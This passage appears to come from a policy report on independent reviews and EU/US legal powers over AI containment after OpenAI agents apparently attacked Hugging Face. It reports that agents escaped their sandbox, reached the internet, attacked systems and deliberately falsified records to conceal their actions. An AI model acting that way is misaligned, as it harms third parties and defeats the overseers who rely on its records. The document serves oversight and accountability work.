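*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

On 29 July the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions or collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. It also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's investigation and planned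 repairs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the reviewers free use of its models for their analysis, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000.

Shortly before, METR had described the access that investigators of such incidents need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The reviewers got only some of that access.

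| Access METR asked for | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

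OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query the main model either.

The review was originally planned to last two days. The reviewers started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and for the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. The reviewers revised their report substantially after each return. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on a small sample chosen by the company under review.

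Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their investigation. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had deliberately falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on AI to read most of the material, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

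METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A buyer could easily read the two reports together and conclude that METR and Redwood had approved OpenAI's new containment. Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved, but provide almost no evidence about whether the rebuilt sandboxes work.

The reviewers thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed, criticizing OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that legislation might have to require it.

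The criticism of the scope is fair, because reviewers cannot determine whether safeguards failed without asking about them. But OpenAI had no duty to admit reviewers, and it gave them more time and data than it had first promised. Companies may offer less access if every voluntary review draws the same criticism as a refusal would, which is an argument for setting the terms of these reviews in law.

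### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. For one review, in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence and a less redacted version of its report (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) found that a section on AI-automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

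METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) is more useful for judging containment. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

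A review also applies only to the models it covers. The section METR reviewed in May concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so a more capable model would need a new argument and review, even if every safeguard stayed the same.

### Which laws reach which companies

All of these reviews depended on the companies' consent. The table shows what the main European and American oversight mechanisms could add as of December 2026.

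| Lever | Model developer | Cloud provider | Sandbox vendor | Can it compel technical evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Only if it also provides a model | Only if it also provides a model | Yes |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | No | No | Not by itself, though signatories agree to supply reports |
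| EU Cyber Resilience Act | For software products it sells | Mostly no | Yes | Reports of exploited flaws now, much more from December 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an investigation |
| White House Accord | Signatories | Google, as a signatory | NVIDIA and Google, as signatories | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

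The European Commission can start by asking for documents. It can also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer complies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

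*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the access that the Commission can demand. It can include the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This is far more access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

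These powers concern access to the model, but the sandbox where an agent runs code is often a separate system. The regulation does not mention sandboxes. The Commission could argue that employee-level access covers the sandbox, or request its settings and network diagrams as additional information. It has no such power over a company that sells only sandboxes, so it would have to get the evidence from a developer that uses the product.

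When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months, including developers not under evaluation. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict reading would cause difficulties because the most experienced evaluators tend to work with the laboratories. METR, for example, has run pilot projects with five large AI companies. The Commission needs outside help because its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

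If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* sets out. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has five years to impose a fine, which gives developers a reason to keep their logs.

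The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, to use independent evaluators in most cases, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model within five days. The chapter also calls for running models in sandboxes, such as virtual machines, partly to stop them from copying their own weights elsewhere. It doesn't specify how to test whether a sandbox can be bypassed, so an auditor still has to ask what testing the developer did.

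### The research exemption

The summer's incidents have become the first test of these powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A simple "yes" would be as hard to check as a vendor's slogan, so the Commission would also need to know which boundary, threat model, configuration and version the answer covers.

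Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission still said publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by SpringLex, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

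The lawyers' argument is strongest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. It is much weaker for any model that was already on sale when the test ran, because the exemption covers only the period before release. About 5% of the agents in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The Commission would have to compare each model's release date with the date of the test.

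The Act's exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that definition does not fit an agent that reached the internet against its developer's wishes very well.

Most publicly known containment failures happened in tests. If the exemption covers all tests, the Commission cannot compel evidence about the environments where developers run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

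### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers some sandbox vendors that the AI Act misses. It applies to software and hardware products that can connect to a device or network and that companies supply commercially in the EU. It generally excludes cloud services that customers only rent, such as AWS's AgentCore, although cloud providers have separate security duties under the EU's NIS2 directive.

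Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited flaw in their products and any severe incident affecting a product's security, including for products already on sale. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so the retailer should hear about an attack on its sandbox even if the public does not.

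An exploited flaw triggers this duty only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates an escape under a vendor's bounty, as happened with PwnEscape, would not trigger it. It is unclear whether an AI agent that exploits a flaw during its developer's own test is a "malicious actor".

Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need to have a list of their products' main software components, which would help an auditor check whether a product contains a vulnerable version of runc. Authorities will be able to demand internal documents about a product's design and how the manufacturer handles flaws.

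The Act normally requires an outside assessment of hypervisors and container runtimes. Open-source ones can avoid it if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation. This may be better for buyers, because anyone can then check the documentation.

### The United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. "An agent cannot bypass this control" is an objective claim, though "our agents are safer" may be too vague to be one. If an advertisement says independent tests support the claim, the company must have those tests. Otherwise, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by considering factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of gathering evidence, and how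 much evidence experts would consider reasonable.

NVIDIA's "AS IS" terms may limit what a customer can recover under a contract, but NVIDIA still needs a reasonable basis for its advertising. An expert would probably not accept a few hundred failed attacks as a reasonable basis for saying that containment "cannot" be bypassed.

The FTC has challenged a similar claim about physical security. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of falsely claiming that the AI-based scanners it sells to schools would detect all weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

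In an investigation, the FTC can compel documents, written answers and testimony from a model developer, a cloud provider or a sandbox vendor, which makes this the broadest of these tools. But the FTC investigates only selected cases, usually after a company has made its claim, and does not approve products in advance. A buyer cannot order an investigation or expect to see the evidence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is due to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for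 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditors will therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against, and the companies will choose their own auditors. Desai (2026) asks in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from a stricter system, but it is a good question. The EU at least lists the business ties that its Commission must consider.

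Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the Accord's six signatories. NVIDIA publishes OpenShell and Google develops gVisor, but the auditors' job is to monitor model safety, which may not include sandbox products. The Accord gives nobody the power to demand evidence. In principle, the FTC could act against a signatory that advertised an independent audit that had not taken place.

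### Secrecy and public checking

Vendors have good reason to keep the details of an unfixed fault from attackers. Sometimes that reason still applies after the first fix is released, because customers may be waiting for their own update, as Ubuntu's users were with CVE-2026-80521.

The risk of helping attackers is a weak argument for keeping the whole design secret. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a security mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. An agent inside a sandbox can explore it for hours, so it may learn a secret design before buyers do. A vendor whose containment would fail if people knew its architecture should not claim that it cannot be bypassed.

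Customer privacy is a legitimate reason to withhold logs, which may contain personal data or passwords. The vendor can often solve this by giving the assessor logs from a test account or letting the assessor read the real ones at the vendor's premises. Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, but an assessor of a sandbox rarely needs the model's weights or training methods. The network routes and access rules matter much more, and they seldom give a company its commercial advantage.

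A vendor can give the reviewer sensitive evidence in a confidential annex, but the public then needs to know whether the annex changes the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

When the EU is considering fining a developer, the Commission can require the company to justify each claim of secrecy in a document, supply a readable public version, and briefly describe every deletion, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the company does not comply, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. A private assessor could put the same terms in a contract, which would discourage a vendor from marking everything confidential.

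Delayed disclosure is appropriate for details that are dangerous only temporarily. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. A firm deadline prevents the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. But it can leave some customers exposed if their vendor is slow to fix the flaw, so the assessor should warn them in time to stop the affected agents.

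For the sales agent, the retailer, the vendor and the assessor could agree on these terms before the review begins:

> The assessor will publish the claim, the scope, the access it had and its conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. The vendor may remove customers' data, trade secrets and, for up to 90 days, the details of an unfixed fault. The assessor will describe each removal and say whether it makes the claim look stronger or weaker.
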